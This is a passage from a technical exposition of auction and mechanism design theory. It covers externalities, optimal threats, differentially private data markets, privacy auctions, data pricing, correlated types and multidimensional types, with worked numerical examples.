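In their 1996 paper, Jehiel and colleagues assume that each buyer privately knows its own value and the harm that its winning would do to each of the others. A licensee might know how far the technology would let it undercut its competitors. Two types with the same value but different harms have the same preferences over winning and paying, so they must get the same payoff. This payoff rises with the value at a rate equal to the chance of winning, so the two types must also have the same chance of winning. A buyer's report about the harm it would cause therefore cannot affect its chance of winning.

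If values and harms are independent, the seller uses the average harm instead. With two buyers, and values and harms uniform on 0 to 100, the average harm is 50, so the index is 2θ_i − 150 and the lowest winning report is 75. Expected revenue is about 111.5, of which 100 comes from the constant terms. The seller can now sell too often as well as too rarely. For example, a buyer with value 80 can win even if the sale harms the other buyer by 95. A buyer with value 70 never wins, even if the sale would cause no harm.

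The seller can still use reports about harm to make threats. With three buyers, it can threaten that if one stays out, the good will go to whichever of the other two reports that it would cause more harm. The higher of the two harms averages 66.7, so the outside option falls to −66.7. If a buyer did stay out, another might exaggerate its harm to get the good for free. To prevent this, the seller can charge the recipient its own value plus the harm that the remaining buyer would have caused, so that the recipient is no better off than if the remaining buyer had received the good.

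#### The harm a loser suffers

*Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999) studies the opposite case, in which each bidder privately knows how much it would suffer if each rival won. With two bidders, a type consists of a value θ_i and a harm h_i. The payoff rises with the value at rate X_i and falls with the harm at rate Y_i, so the information rent adds up the effects of changes in both. The total must be the same whether we raise the value or the harm first, which rules out many allocation rules that otherwise look reasonable.

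The problem becomes simple again if the seller always sells to one of two bidders. Then Y_i = 1 − X_i, and the payoff is

(θ_i + h_i) X_i − h_i − P_i.

Only the sum θ_i + h_i affects how a bidder ranks its options. A bidder with value 60 and harm 40 therefore bids 100 in a second-price auction and beats one with value 80 and harm 10, who bids 90. If the distribution of this sum is regular and the bidders are symmetric, the second-price auction earns the most revenue of any auction that always sells. With more bidders, each bids its value plus the average harm it would suffer if a rival won. In that case, Jehiel and colleagues prove this revenue result only for auctions that treat bidders alike and accept a single number as a bid.

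With several rivals, an ascending auction can earn more than a sealed-bid one. Jehiel and Moldovanu credit this result to Gopal Das Varma in their survey. Suppose a firm values a licence at 50 and would lose 60 if firm B won, but nothing if firm C won. In a sealed-bid auction it bids 80, its value plus the average harm of 30. In an ascending auction it can see who drops out, and if only B remains, it will bid up to 110. Revenue equivalence doesn't apply, because the two auctions may have different winners.

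Private harm also limits what the seller can charge for not selling. If harms vary between 20 and 40 and the seller always keeps the good, every type gets the same outcome and so must pay the same amount. The seller can charge each bidder at most 20, since a bidder with a harm of 20 would refuse to pay more. Jehiel and colleagues prove more generally that the seller needs to check participation for only one type of each bidder. When a sale can only harm the other bidders, this is the type with the lowest value and the mildest harm.

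They also find that a small reserve price can be worse than none. With values and harms both uniform on 0 to 100, a reserve between 0 and 20.7 is never optimal. As the seller's value for the good rises, the best reserve stays at zero at first and then jumps above 20.7. A small reserve raises the price when only one bidder competes, but it also has the larger effect of making the others less afraid of losing.

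### Threats that hurt some types more than others

A threat of −30 is equally bad for every type, so it changes payments but not the allocation. Figueroa and Skreta show that the allocation can change too when the outside option depends on the bidder's type. They consider a developer whose invention is worth 500,000 − 500,000c to one large company, where the company's private cost c is uniform on 0 to 1. The best posted price is $250,000, which the company accepts half the time, so expected revenue is $125,000.

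If the developer could instead make the invention open source, and this would cost the company $100,000 whatever its type, the developer could charge an extra $100,000 for not doing so. Expected revenue would rise to $225,000, but the company would still get the invention only half the time.

Now suppose that open-sourcing the invention gives the company 100,000 − 1,000,000c. This would benefit a company with c below 0.1, so the developer shouldn't threaten to do so with certainty. The best threat is to toss a coin between open-sourcing and keeping the invention, which gives a company that refuses to buy an expected payoff of 50,000 − 500,000c. An increase in c now reduces the value of the invention and the value of refusing by the same amount. Buying is therefore worth $450,000 more than refusing for every type, so the developer can charge that amount and always sell.

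The threat is also believable, because the developer has no other buyer and loses nothing by keeping the invention or giving it away. *The role of optimal threats in auction design* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2009) shows that other outside options can make the seller sell more often than is efficient. The payment identity still holds in all these cases, but the seller can no longer choose the allocation and then set the constant term, because the type that gains least from taking part may depend on the allocation.

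## Payments when everyone benefits from a shared estimate

Pooling data makes a shared estimate more accurate for everyone who uses it, whereas a licence sale can hurt firms that buy nothing. In the model of Fallah and colleagues, the payment identity has an additional term, the estimate's expected error. This term does not enter the information rent, so a platform can pay for a shared estimate far more easily than a town can pay for a bridge.

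### What users give up

Suppose a platform wants to estimate an unknown average, such as the share of patients who respond to a drug. Each of n users holds one number, equal to the average plus a deviation. The deviations are independent, with mean zero, variance VAR and absolute value at most 1/2. If a user's number is 1 for a response and 0 for none, and half of all patients respond, VAR is 1/4, the largest value the model allows.

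Publishing an estimate may reveal something about the people whose data it uses. Differential privacy measures this risk. User i's privacy loss is ε_i if changing only that user's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^(ε_i). With a loss of zero, the user's data have no effect on what the platform publishes. With a loss of 0.066, the probabilities can change by about 7%, and with a loss of 1.02, they can almost triple.

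To limit these losses, the platform takes a weighted average of the data, with weights w_i that add up to 1. It then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero, with variance 2/η². User i's privacy loss is w_i η, so a user gets more protection from a smaller weight or from more noise. The weights add up to 1, so the privacy losses add up to η. The estimate's mean squared error (MSE) is therefore

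MSE = 2/(Σ ε_j)² + VAR × Σ w_j², with w_j = ε_j/Σ ε_k.

The first term comes from the added noise and the second from the limited sample. Fallah and colleagues prove that, for given limits on the privacy losses, no other method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of users. They call this arrangement central because users give the platform their raw data and trust it to add the noise.

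User i's type θ_i is their cost per unit of privacy loss ε_i. User i receives a payment t_i, which is −p_i in the notation used so far. A participant's total cost is MSE + θ_i ε_i − t_i. A user who stays out must estimate from their own number alone, and bears an error of VAR. Users can lie about θ_i but not about their data.

### The error enters the payment but not the rent

Let M_i(r) be the expected MSE when user i reports r and the others are honest, and let ε̄_i(r) be user i's expected privacy loss. The user's benefit before payment is

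B_i(r, θ_i) = −M_i(r) − θ_i ε̄_i(r).

Its derivative with respect to the true type, which the envelope argument uses, is −ε̄_i(r). The error does not appear in the derivative because a person's privacy sensitivity does not affect how much an inaccurate estimate hurts them.

The payoff falls as the type rises, so the most sensitive type, b_i, gains least from taking part. Adding up the changes from b_i downwards gives

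U_i(θ_i) = U_i(b_i) + ∫ ε̄_i(s) ds, with s running from θ_i to b_i.

Participation requires U_i(b_i) to be at least −VAR, so we can write it as −VAR + d_i, where d_i is not negative. The money a user receives is the payoff minus the benefit:

T_i(θ_i) = M_i(θ_i) − VAR + θ_i ε̄_i(θ_i) + ∫ ε̄_i(s) ds + d_i.

This is Fallah and colleagues' payment identity. It holds alongside a monotonicity condition that reporting a higher sensitivity never increases a user's average privacy loss. A platform that wants to keep its costs down sets d_i to zero.

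The privacy cost and the integral are what any buyer would pay a seller with a private cost. The new term is M_i − VAR. The user receives the difference if the platform's estimate is worse than the user's own data, and pays it if the estimate is better.

The error has to enter the payment one for one so that users have no reason to manipulate the estimate. Take two users with VAR = 1/4 and types uniform on 1 to 2, and suppose both have type 1.2. If the platform left the error out of the payment, either user would gain by understating their sensitivity. Reporting 1.15 makes the platform rely more on that user's data, which lowers the error by 0.011, while the user loses only 0.004 in other ways. With the full payment, any change in the error changes the payment by the same amount, so the user gains nothing from it.

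In the bridge example, each resident's type was their value for the shared outcome, so the outcome entered the payment integral and residents kept an information rent on it. Here the platform knows exactly how much each user values accuracy, so users earn a rent only on their privacy.

Fallah and colleagues require honesty to be optimal only at the interim stage. However, they propose applying the payment formula to each list of reports separately, which makes honesty optimal whatever the others report. This guarantee is stronger than the one in the oil lease because another user's lie can change how accurate the estimate is, but not how much accuracy is worth to you.

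### Why the error counts n + 1 times

The platform wants to minimise the estimate's error plus everything it pays. Averaging a user's rent over types works as it did for the seller, except that the rent now goes to the types below. If the platform buys privacy from type s, every type below s could have claimed to be s, and the user has such a type with probability F_i(s). The average payment is therefore

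E[T_i] = E[MSE + ψ_i(θ_i) ε_i] − VAR, where ψ_i(θ_i) = θ_i + F_i(θ_i)/f_i(θ_i).

This ψ_i is the virtual cost. For types uniform on 1 to 2 it is 2θ_i − 1, so a unit of privacy loss from type 1.2 costs the platform 1.4. Of this, 1.2 compensates the user and 0.2 is rent for less sensitive types. Adding the n payments to the platform's own error gives an expected total cost of

E[(n + 1) MSE + Σ ψ_i(θ_i) ε_i] − n VAR.

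The platform bears its own loss from the estimate's error and the loss of each of the n users, because it must compensate users when the estimate gets worse and can charge them when it gets better.

A planner who cared about everybody's costs would minimise (n + 1) MSE + Σ θ_i ε_i. The platform gives accuracy the same weight and differs only in using virtual costs instead of true ones. If everyone has type 1.2, it takes only 5% less privacy from each user than the planner would. The bridge company, by contrast, built almost nothing in a large town because it used virtual values.

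### Privacy levels that fall gradually

In an auction, expected revenue is linear in the winning probabilities, so the seller maximizes it by giving the whole good to the bidder with the highest virtual value. But an estimate's error isn't linear in the privacy losses, and relying on a single user wastes the other users' data.

An example from Fallah and colleagues shows how giving a few people too much weight increases the estimate's error. Suppose that 9,900 users accept a privacy loss of 0.01 and another 100 accept a loss of 1. If the platform uses all the privacy loss that users accept, half of the total weight goes to those 100 people. With VAR = 1/4, the error is about 0.0007. Equal weights reduce it to about 0.0002, even though the 100 tolerant users then lose no more privacy than anyone else.

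When virtual costs rise with the type, the best privacy loss in the central arrangement is

ε_i = S² (λ − ψ_i)/(2(n + 1) VAR) if ψ_i is below λ, and zero otherwise,

where S is the sum of the privacy losses and λ is a cut-off that depends on all the reports. The platform can compute these quantities quickly by sorting the users by virtual cost and trying each possible cut-off. With two users, one of whom reports 1.2, the other's privacy loss changes as follows.

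| Report | Privacy loss | Weight in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.78 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 0.47 | 23% |
| 1.57 or more | 0 | 0% |

The cut-off determines who is left out, as a reserve price does, but users below it aren't all treated the same, so a single critical report can't determine their payments. Each user's rent is the area under this declining curve, which is 0.19 for type 1.2.

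Whether the levels are gradual depends on what the platform is buying. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) uses the same virtual costs for a buyer of data samples, and finds that in a relaxed version of the problem the buyer should get every sample from one seller. Each seller can supply as many samples as the buyer wants, so the buyer has no reason to use anyone but the cheapest. In Fallah and colleagues' model, however, each user has only one number, and putting more weight on it makes the estimate depend more on that person's deviation.

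### From two users to a thousand

Suppose that every user reports 1.2, and VAR is still 1/4. By symmetry they all have the same privacy loss ε, and the platform minimises

(n + 1)[2/(nε)² + VAR/n] + 1.4nε.

Setting the derivative to zero gives ε³ = 4(n + 1)/(1.4n³). For two users, ε³ is 1.071, so ε is 1.02 and the error is 2/(2.05)² + 1/8, or 0.60. The table shows the payment formula applied to each list of reports.

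| Users | Privacy loss of each | MSE | MSE − VAR | Privacy cost and rent | Each user receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.066 | 0.048 | −0.20 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | −0.24 | 0.02 | −0.22 |

With two users, the platform's estimate is much less accurate than either user's own number, because of all the noise that protects them. Each user receives 0.35 for this loss of accuracy, but only because the model makes participants use the platform's estimate. In practice they would still have their own data and could ignore a worse estimate, so the platform wouldn't owe them the 0.35.

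With a hundred users, the estimate is worth 0.20 more to each of them than their own data, and the privacy they lose is worth 0.08, so each pays the platform 0.12. A user who reported 1.3 while everyone else reported 1.2 would be above the cut-off. The platform wouldn't use that person's data and would charge them 0.20 for the estimate.

The error falls with more users mainly because more people benefit from accuracy, not because there are more data. The noise depends only on the total privacy loss, and when all users have the same virtual cost, a given total costs the platform the same whether it comes from ten people or a thousand. If users had no interest in the estimate, the factor n + 1 would be 1 and the total privacy loss would stay at 1.42 for any number of users. The error with a hundred users would then be about 1.00 instead of 0.048.

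#### If the platform cannot charge

Fallah and colleagues define payments to users as non-negative, but in this example their formula gives negative payments when there are about 38 or more users. They don't impose the restriction in their propositions. The formula is correct if the platform can charge users, for example through a subscription.

If the platform can't charge users, it could keep the same privacy levels and raise the constants d_i until nobody pays. It can do better by taking more data. Suppose it imposes a privacy loss of 0.116 on each of the hundred users, whatever they report, and no money changes hands. The error is then 0.017. The most sensitive type, 2, has a total disutility of 0.017 + 0.232 = 0.249, just under the 0.25 it would bear by staying out. Nobody can gain by lying, since reports have no effect. This resembles online services that are free in exchange for users'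 data, and it suggests that a ban on charging users could leave them with less privacy.

### If people who stay out also see the estimate

Many estimates are public. Even patients who refused to share their records can read about a new treatment. Fallah and colleagues therefore consider a variant in which a person who stays out still benefits from an estimate based on the other n − 1 users. The only change to the payment identity is that the expected error of that estimate replaces VAR.

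The new outside option does not depend on the user's type or on the privacy levels the platform chooses for n users. Like the seller's threat in the licence sale, it changes only the constant terms, so the optimal privacy levels stay the same.

When a hundred users all report 1.2, the estimate from any 99 of them has an error of 0.0486 and is almost as good as the full one. The platform can no longer charge for access and has to cover each user's privacy cost, so each user receives 0.08 instead of paying 0.12.

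The paper's main text states that payments then increase and the platform's cost decreases. The claim about cost appears to be a slip. The platform's cost is the error plus the payments, and the error hasn't changed, so the cost rises with the payments. Here it rises by 100 × (0.25 − 0.0486), or about 20.

Payments don't always rise either. With two users, the variant formula lowers the payment from 1.77 to 1.14, because an estimate from the one remaining user would have an error of 0.88. But a person who stayed out would surely rely on their own data instead, which would keep the payment at 1.77. In this example, the public estimate improves the outside option only if there are at least ten users.

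The result also assumes that when a user refuses, the platform still makes the best estimate it can for the remaining users. If it could commit to publishing a worse estimate, or none, after any refusal, it would pay less. As with the seller who threatened to give away a licence, users may doubt that the platform would carry out the threat, since a poor estimate hurts the platform too.

### Users who add their own noise

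Users in the central arrangement must trust the platform with their raw data. In the local arrangement, each user adds Laplace noise before sharing anything. The payment identity and the factor n + 1 stay the same, but the error is now

MSE = Σ w_i² (VAR + 2/ε_i²).

Fallah and colleagues prove that the platform never does better this way, and it can do much worse because every data point now contains noise. Halving a user's privacy loss quadruples the variance of their noise, so giving many people a small privacy loss each produces almost useless data.

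Suppose again that a hundred users all report 1.2. The platform does best to buy from only four of them, each with a privacy loss of about 2.6, and the error is 0.135. The other 96 lose no privacy and pay 0.115 for the estimate. If one of the four reported slightly more than 1.2, they would lose their place to another user and their privacy loss would drop from 2.6 to zero. This is closer to an ordinary auction than the central arrangement is, where privacy loss changes gradually with the report.

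In the later paper *Bridging Central and Local Differential Privacy in Data Acquisition Mechanisms*, Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues study users who have different sensitivities to the two kinds of privacy loss.

### Buying data from people with no stake in the result

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) began the study of auctions for private data. In its model, a buyer wants to know how many people in a fixed population have some trait, such as an embarrassing medical condition. The people gain nothing from the answer. The buyer has no distribution of privacy costs, so it can't compute virtual costs.

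Ghosh and Roth first ask how much privacy people must lose for a count to be accurate. If there are 1,000 people and the buyer wants an estimate within 25 of the truth at least two times in three, at least 900 people must each have a privacy loss of at least 0.01. If more than 100 people lost less than this, at least 50 of them would have the same answer. Flipping those 50 answers would change the true count by 50, but the distribution of the estimate would change too little for the estimate to be accurate enough in both cases.

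The auction buys a privacy loss of 0.01 from each of the 900 people with the lowest reported costs, and pays them all at the cost per unit reported by the 901st. If that cost is 20, each of the 900 receives 0.20. The 901st person's cost is again the critical report, which here is the highest cost a person could have reported and still sold. The resulting count is within 160 of the truth at least two times in three, so the auction comes within a constant factor of the best accuracy possible with this much privacy.

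Everyone who sells loses the same amount of privacy. Fallah and colleagues attribute this to Ghosh and Roth's worst-case approach, which uses no distributions. The quantity being estimated also matters. One person's answer can't replace another's in a count of a fixed population, but in the drug example all users' data come from the same distribution, so the platform can rely more on people who care less about privacy.

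#### When the price of privacy is itself private

This substitution is safe only if privacy sensitivity is unrelated to the data. Ghosh and Roth describe a woman who demands much more for her data after visiting an oncologist, so her price alone reveals something about her health. If sick people generally ask for more, a platform that drops the most sensitive users will underestimate how many people are sick. Fallah and colleagues assume that users learn their sensitivity before their medical data exist, and leave the case where the two are related to later work.

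Ghosh and Roth prove that there is no general way to compensate people for what their prices reveal. If costs can be arbitrarily high, no mechanism that people join voluntarily can both protect the reported costs and guarantee an error below half the population, which you could already reach by always guessing one half.

Any better guarantee requires a total privacy loss of at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If everyone's cost per unit is at least 1,000, the buyer must therefore pay at least 290. But the total payment is visible, and under differential privacy an outcome that is impossible for one list of reports must be impossible for every list, so the buyer would have to pay at least 290 even if everyone's cost were tiny. Repeating the argument with higher and higher costs rules out every finite payment.

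The buyer could set a maximum cost, but people with higher costs would then stay out, which brings back the bias the auction was supposed to remove.

#### Later models

In *Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents*, Cummings, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) also let users benefit from a better estimate. Fallah and colleagues say that this model uses the same kind of weighted average with Laplace noise and gives users different levels of privacy. They say their own work adds users who may lie about their privacy costs, which makes the payment identity necessary. It also adds the local arrangement and the proof that the estimator is close to the best possible.

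Work from 2026 has mostly gone back to sellers who care only about money. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) designs auctions for federated learning, in which many devices train one model without uploading their raw data. A client's privacy cost is again its type times its privacy loss, but the payment alone has to cover this cost, and the trained model's value to the clients plays no part. Clients report both their type and their own limit on privacy loss, and the auction must give them a reason to report both truthfully. In Fallah and colleagues' model, the platform sets the privacy loss, so clients have no limit to misreport.

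*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies sellers whose data differ in precision. When the buyer knows each seller's quality, it ranks sellers by price times variance, which is the price of a unit of statistical information. Suppose one seller asks 2 per sample for data with variance 3, and another asks 4 for data with variance 1. Their scores are 6 and 4, so the second seller offers cheaper information despite charging more per sample. If the buyer needs a fixed amount of information and the lowest score wins, the payment identity sets the winner's price at 6 per sample, the highest price that would still have won.

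### Prices based on contribution

Machine learning researchers often value data by how much it improves a model. The leave-one-out method measures how much removing one source lowers performance. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a source's contribution over all the groups of other sources it could join. Both look like natural prices for data, including data for training language models.

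*From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025; also circulated as *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*) shows that neither leave-one-out nor Shapley values make good prices when sellers have private costs. In the model, a platform asks each seller to report a cost factor, then chooses how much data to take from each to maximise the buyers' benefit minus the reported costs. In one simulation, three sellers supply data to a buyer who wants to estimate an average. A seller with a true cost of 5 does best to report 9 under leave-one-out prices and 8 under Shapley prices. The false report under Shapley prices raises the total social cost by 8%.

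A smaller example shows where the leave-one-out price goes wrong. Two sellers supply amounts w_1 and w_2, and the buyer values the total, W = w_1 + w_2, at 12W − W²/2. Each seller's cost is half the square of its amount, multiplied by its cost factor, which is 1 for both sellers.

| Seller 1 reports | Amount from seller 1 | Amount from seller 2 | Leave-one-out price | Seller 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
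| 1 (honest) | 4 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.48 | 3.60 |

If seller 1 dropped out, seller 2 would supply 6 units instead of 4, so the buyer would lose only 10. But seller 2's cost would rise from 8 to 18. Seller 1's participation therefore also saves seller 2 a cost of 10, which the leave-one-out price ignores. Because seller 1 is paid for only part of what it contributes, it exaggerates its cost in order to supply less.

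Under the payment identity, seller 1 receives its cost of 8 plus a rent of 12, or 20 in all. This equals the 10 that the buyer gains plus the 10 that seller 2 saves. Fan and colleagues prove that the Myerson payment is the smallest that keeps sellers honest and willing to take part. Even so, it is twice the leave-one-out price here.

They also prove that this payment equals the Clarke–Groves payment if the platform faces no constraints on the amounts it chooses. This condition seems stronger than necessary. By the envelope argument, a seller's rent under either payment is the extra welfare the seller brings, whatever constraints the platform faces, provided the platform can operate without that seller.

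All of this assumes the platform knows how much the data are worth to buyers. Fan and colleagues show that if buyers can misreport that too, no mechanism can always choose the best exchange of data while keeping everyone honest and willing to take part and covering all payments without outside money.

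## Where the identity stops determining payments

The payment identity comes from comparing two types that make the same report. This comparison requires independent types, a single private number for each agent, and payments that depend only on the reports. If one of these assumptions fails, the seller may be able to take the whole information rent, or no payments may support the allocation it wants.

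### Correlated types and side bets

Myerson gave an example without independence, in which two bidders each value a good at either 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. Each bidder therefore believes that the other has the same value with probability 2/3.

The seller gives the good to the bidder with the higher value, breaking ties at random, and the winner pays their value. A bidder who reports 10 must accept a side bet, paying 30 if the other reports 100 and receiving 15 if the other reports 10. For an honest bidder of type 10, the bet is worth ⅔ × 15 − ⅓ × 30 = 0. A bidder of type 100 who reports 10 would win one time in six and pay 10, for an expected gain of 15 before the bet. But this bidder is more likely than a bidder of type 10 to face a rival of type 100, so the bet costs them ⅔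 × 30 − ⅓ × 15 = 15, which cancels the gain. With independent types, the bet would have the same expected value for both types, so it could not discourage the lie.

Both types expect a payoff of zero, and the seller earns 70 on average, which is the average of the higher of the two bidders' values. If the seller is not allowed to pay bidders, it can earn at most 66⅔ on average, which it does by keeping the good when both values are 10 and selling it for 100 otherwise.

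Cremer and McLean generalized the example in two papers. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) gives conditions under which a seller can take the full surplus even if each buyer's value depends on the others' types. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) gives the exact conditions under which this is possible for a single object.

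Their auction begins with an ordinary second-price auction, as *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) describes it. The seller then charges each bidder an extra amount that depends only on the other bidders' reports. Since bidders cannot influence their own extra charge, reporting honestly remains a dominant strategy. In Myerson's example, the seller would charge a bidder an extra 60 if the rival reports 100 and pay the bidder 30 if the rival reports 10.

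| Bidder's type | Chance that the rival has type 10 | Expected profit in the second-price auction | Expected extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 30 | 30 |

The ex post payment identity still holds when types are correlated, because it determines a bidder's payment only up to an amount that depends on the others' reports. With independent types, every type of the bidder expects this amount to be the same, so it is a constant at the interim stage. Correlation makes the expected amount vary with the bidder's type, because the type changes what the bidder expects the others to report. The seller can use this variation to take back the bidder's rent.

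For this to work, the seller must be able to choose the expected charge for each type separately. The seller can find suitable charges if the types' beliefs, meaning the probabilities each type assigns to the other bidders' possible types, are linearly independent. If honesty only has to be optimal at the interim stage, a weaker condition, convex independence, is enough. It requires that no type's beliefs be a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showed in 1992 that, with infinitely many types, a similar condition lets the seller leave each agent with arbitrarily little surplus. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) gives an example in which the seller still cannot take all of the surplus.

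### Why sellers rarely take everything

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, call these results a puzzle. The results suggest, unrealistically, that private information is often worth nothing to the person who has it and that sellers should normally use complicated bets.

One reason is the size of the payments. Suppose the two bidders have the same type with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3, so their types are almost independent. The seller must charge a bidder about 1,125 if the rival reports 100 and pay the bidder about 1,080 if the rival reports 10. These bets raise the seller's expected revenue to only 77.05, from the 74.5 it could earn by offering the good at 100. A bidder who dislikes risk would not accept them, and a bidder without 1,125 in cash could not pay. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003),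 Jacques Robert proved that full extraction fails if bidders are averse to risk or have limited liability.

Bidders may also coordinate. In Myerson's version of the auction, both bidders always reporting 10 is also an equilibrium. The seller then gives away the good and pays out 20. Myerson notes that other versions avoid this equilibrium.

The seller must also know how the types are correlated. Suppose it designs the extra charges for a 2/3 probability that the types match, but the true probability is 0.6. A bidder of type 10 then loses 6 on average by taking part. If the true probability is 0.75, a bidder of type 100 loses 15. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for bidders who take part, but some types would rather stay out. With independent types and ex post payments, a seller who has the distribution wrong loses revenue, but no bidder expects to lose by taking part.

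Fu and colleagues offer a partial remedy for a seller who has a short list of possible distributions and can observe past draws from the true one. The extra charge can depend on those draws as well as on the rivals' reports. The number of draws needed is the number of candidate distributions minus the dimension of the space they span, plus one. With two different candidates, a single draw is enough, even if identifying the true distribution would take thousands.

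Lopomo and colleagues consider a seller who knows only a range of beliefs that each type might hold. The seller can still extract the full surplus if the ranges are narrow, but not if they are wide. When the ranges for different types overlap enough, the seller can do no better than offer everyone the same contract, which looks more like what real sellers do.

The bets also require a bidder's beliefs about the others to reveal its own value. If a bidder could have the same beliefs whether its value was 10 or 100, no bet on the rival's report would separate the two types. Economists disagree about how common it is for beliefs to reveal values. Almost all priors with a fixed, finite number of types allow full extraction. But Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that this conclusion depends on using a family of priors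 that is not convex, meaning that it leaves out some mixtures of its members. Later authors reached different answers by defining "almost all" differently.

#### What ex post constraints restore

An ex post participation constraint removes most of this power. The seller can no longer charge 60 to a bidder who gets nothing, so it does best by setting the constant term to zero for every list of rivals' reports. The conditional virtual value then determines revenue, as it did for interdependent values.

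With only two possible types, the virtual value of type 10 is 10 minus 90 times the odds that the bidder's type is 100 rather than 10. These odds are 1 to 2 if the rival's type is 10 and 2 to 1 if it is 100, so the virtual value is −35 or −170. Both are negative, so the seller should never sell to type 10. It then earns 66⅔, the same as when it could not pay the bidders.

The best auction can be hard to find even with the formula. Without the regularity and affiliation conditions, selling to the highest conditional virtual value may not be incentive compatible. Fu and colleagues report that finding the best auction without lotteries is then NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Amir Ronen's simpler auction always earns at least half of the best ex post revenue. It offers the highest bidder the price that maximizes expected revenue given everyone else's reports.

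Correlated information also remains valuable to a seller. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) cites a result that, even under ex post participation constraints, the best revenue from using a signal about a buyer's value can be arbitrarily many times higher when the buyer cannot see the signal than when the buyer can.

### More than one private number

When each type is one private number, we can rank the types, and an allocation rule is acceptable if higher types never get less, but types with two numbers have no such ranking. Suppose a buyer has one value for a software firm's full package and another for its basic package, and the firm wants to assign the packages as follows.

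| Type | Value of the full package | Value of the basic package | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | Full package |
| B | 30 | 20 | Basic package |
| C | 50 | 10 | Neither |

No two types could raise their combined value by swapping what they get. With one private number, this condition would be enough for suitable payments to exist. Here no prices work. The full package must cost at least 50, or C would buy it. The basic package must then cost at least 30, or A would switch to it, but B will pay only 20 for the basic package.

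The problem appears when all three types trade in a circle. If A takes B's basic package, B takes nothing and C takes A's full package, the total value rises from 80 to 90. Cyclic monotonicity requires that no circle of types, however long, can raise total value this way. It is necessary and sufficient for honest reporting.

If an allocation rule satisfies this condition, the payment identity largely still holds. The information rent is still the accumulated effect of moving from a low type to the actual one, and it is the same whichever route we take between them. But the convenient method for finding the best rule no longer works. Rochet and Choné describe this method as first computing the agent's expected rent from the allocation, then choosing the allocation that maximises the surplus left after the rent. With several private numbers, the allocation chosen in the second step must also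 satisfy the condition on every cycle of types. There is also no single group of "higher types" whose rent the seller could attribute to a given type, so the usual virtual value is not available.

#### A private weight on accuracy

In the data platform of Fallah and colleagues, every user gives the same known weight to the estimate's error, so the payment can exactly offset any change in the error. Now suppose some users care twice as much about accuracy, and only they know it.

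In the earlier example, two users each have a privacy sensitivity of 1.2. If one of them reports 1.15 instead, the error falls by 0.011. This reduction is worth 0.022 to a user with weight 2, but the payment offsets only 0.011 of that benefit. The false report also lowers the user's utility by 0.004 in other ways, leaving a net gain of 0.007.

The platform cannot fix this by changing the payments alone. If privacy levels depend only on the reported sensitivity, users with weights of 1 and 2 face the same choices, and no single payment can cancel the error for both. The privacy levels must depend on the weight as well. With α_i for user i's weight, and ε̄_i and M_i for the expected privacy loss and error, a smooth rule must satisfy

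∂ε̄_i/∂α_i = ∂M_i/∂θ_i.

A higher sensitivity leads to a less accurate estimate, so a user who cares more about accuracy must give up exactly the right amount of additional privacy. A planner who minimises everyone's total cost satisfies this condition automatically and can use Clarke–Groves payments, but a platform that minimises its own cost has to impose it separately.

#### When even the efficient rule fails

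Clarke–Groves payments work on the data platform because one user's type does not affect how much anyone else values accuracy. They may fail when values are interdependent.

Suppose bidder 1 knows both her own taste for a painting, a, and its quality, c. The painting is worth a + c to her and 40 + c to bidder 2, so she should get it whenever a is above 40. She values it at 80 both when a is 60 and c is 20, where she should win, and when a is 20 and c is 60, where she should lose. Her preferences about winning and paying are the same in both cases, so she will make whichever report suits her better. At any price other than 80, she would lie in one of the two cases, and at 80 she is indifferent. But if a were 50 and c were 20, she should win, yet the painting would be worth only 70 to her and she would refuse to pay 80.

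Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved that problems of this kind generally make efficient design impossible when agents' signals are independent and multidimensional. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) add in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* that the impossibility also holds for correlated signals under ex post incentive constraints.

#### Private value functions

The way a bidder turns signals into a value may also be private. Two oil companies with the same test results may disagree about what a field is worth, and the seller may not know how either company arrives at its value. Eden, Goldner and Zheng (2021) show in *Private Interdependent Valuations* that such bidders can lie in many more ways.

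In their example, Alice and Bob both value a good at the product of their signals, and both signals are 1. A mechanism without lotteries must choose one of them, say Alice. Suppose instead that Bob's signal is 0 and he values the good at 0.5 plus his signal. The good is then worth nothing to Alice and 0.5 to Bob, so the mechanism must give it to Bob for at most 0.5 if it is to guarantee any positive fraction of the highest value. But then Bob could report this signal and this way of valuing the good in the original case too, and get a good worth 1 to him for at most 0.5. He gains from misreporting even though the values satisfy single crossing.

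Eden, Goldner and Zheng prove that, apart from minor exceptions, a bidder's reported signal and value function can affect its chance of winning only through the value they imply. Bidder i's private information therefore again reduces to one number, v_i, and the payment identity applies with v_i in place of the type.

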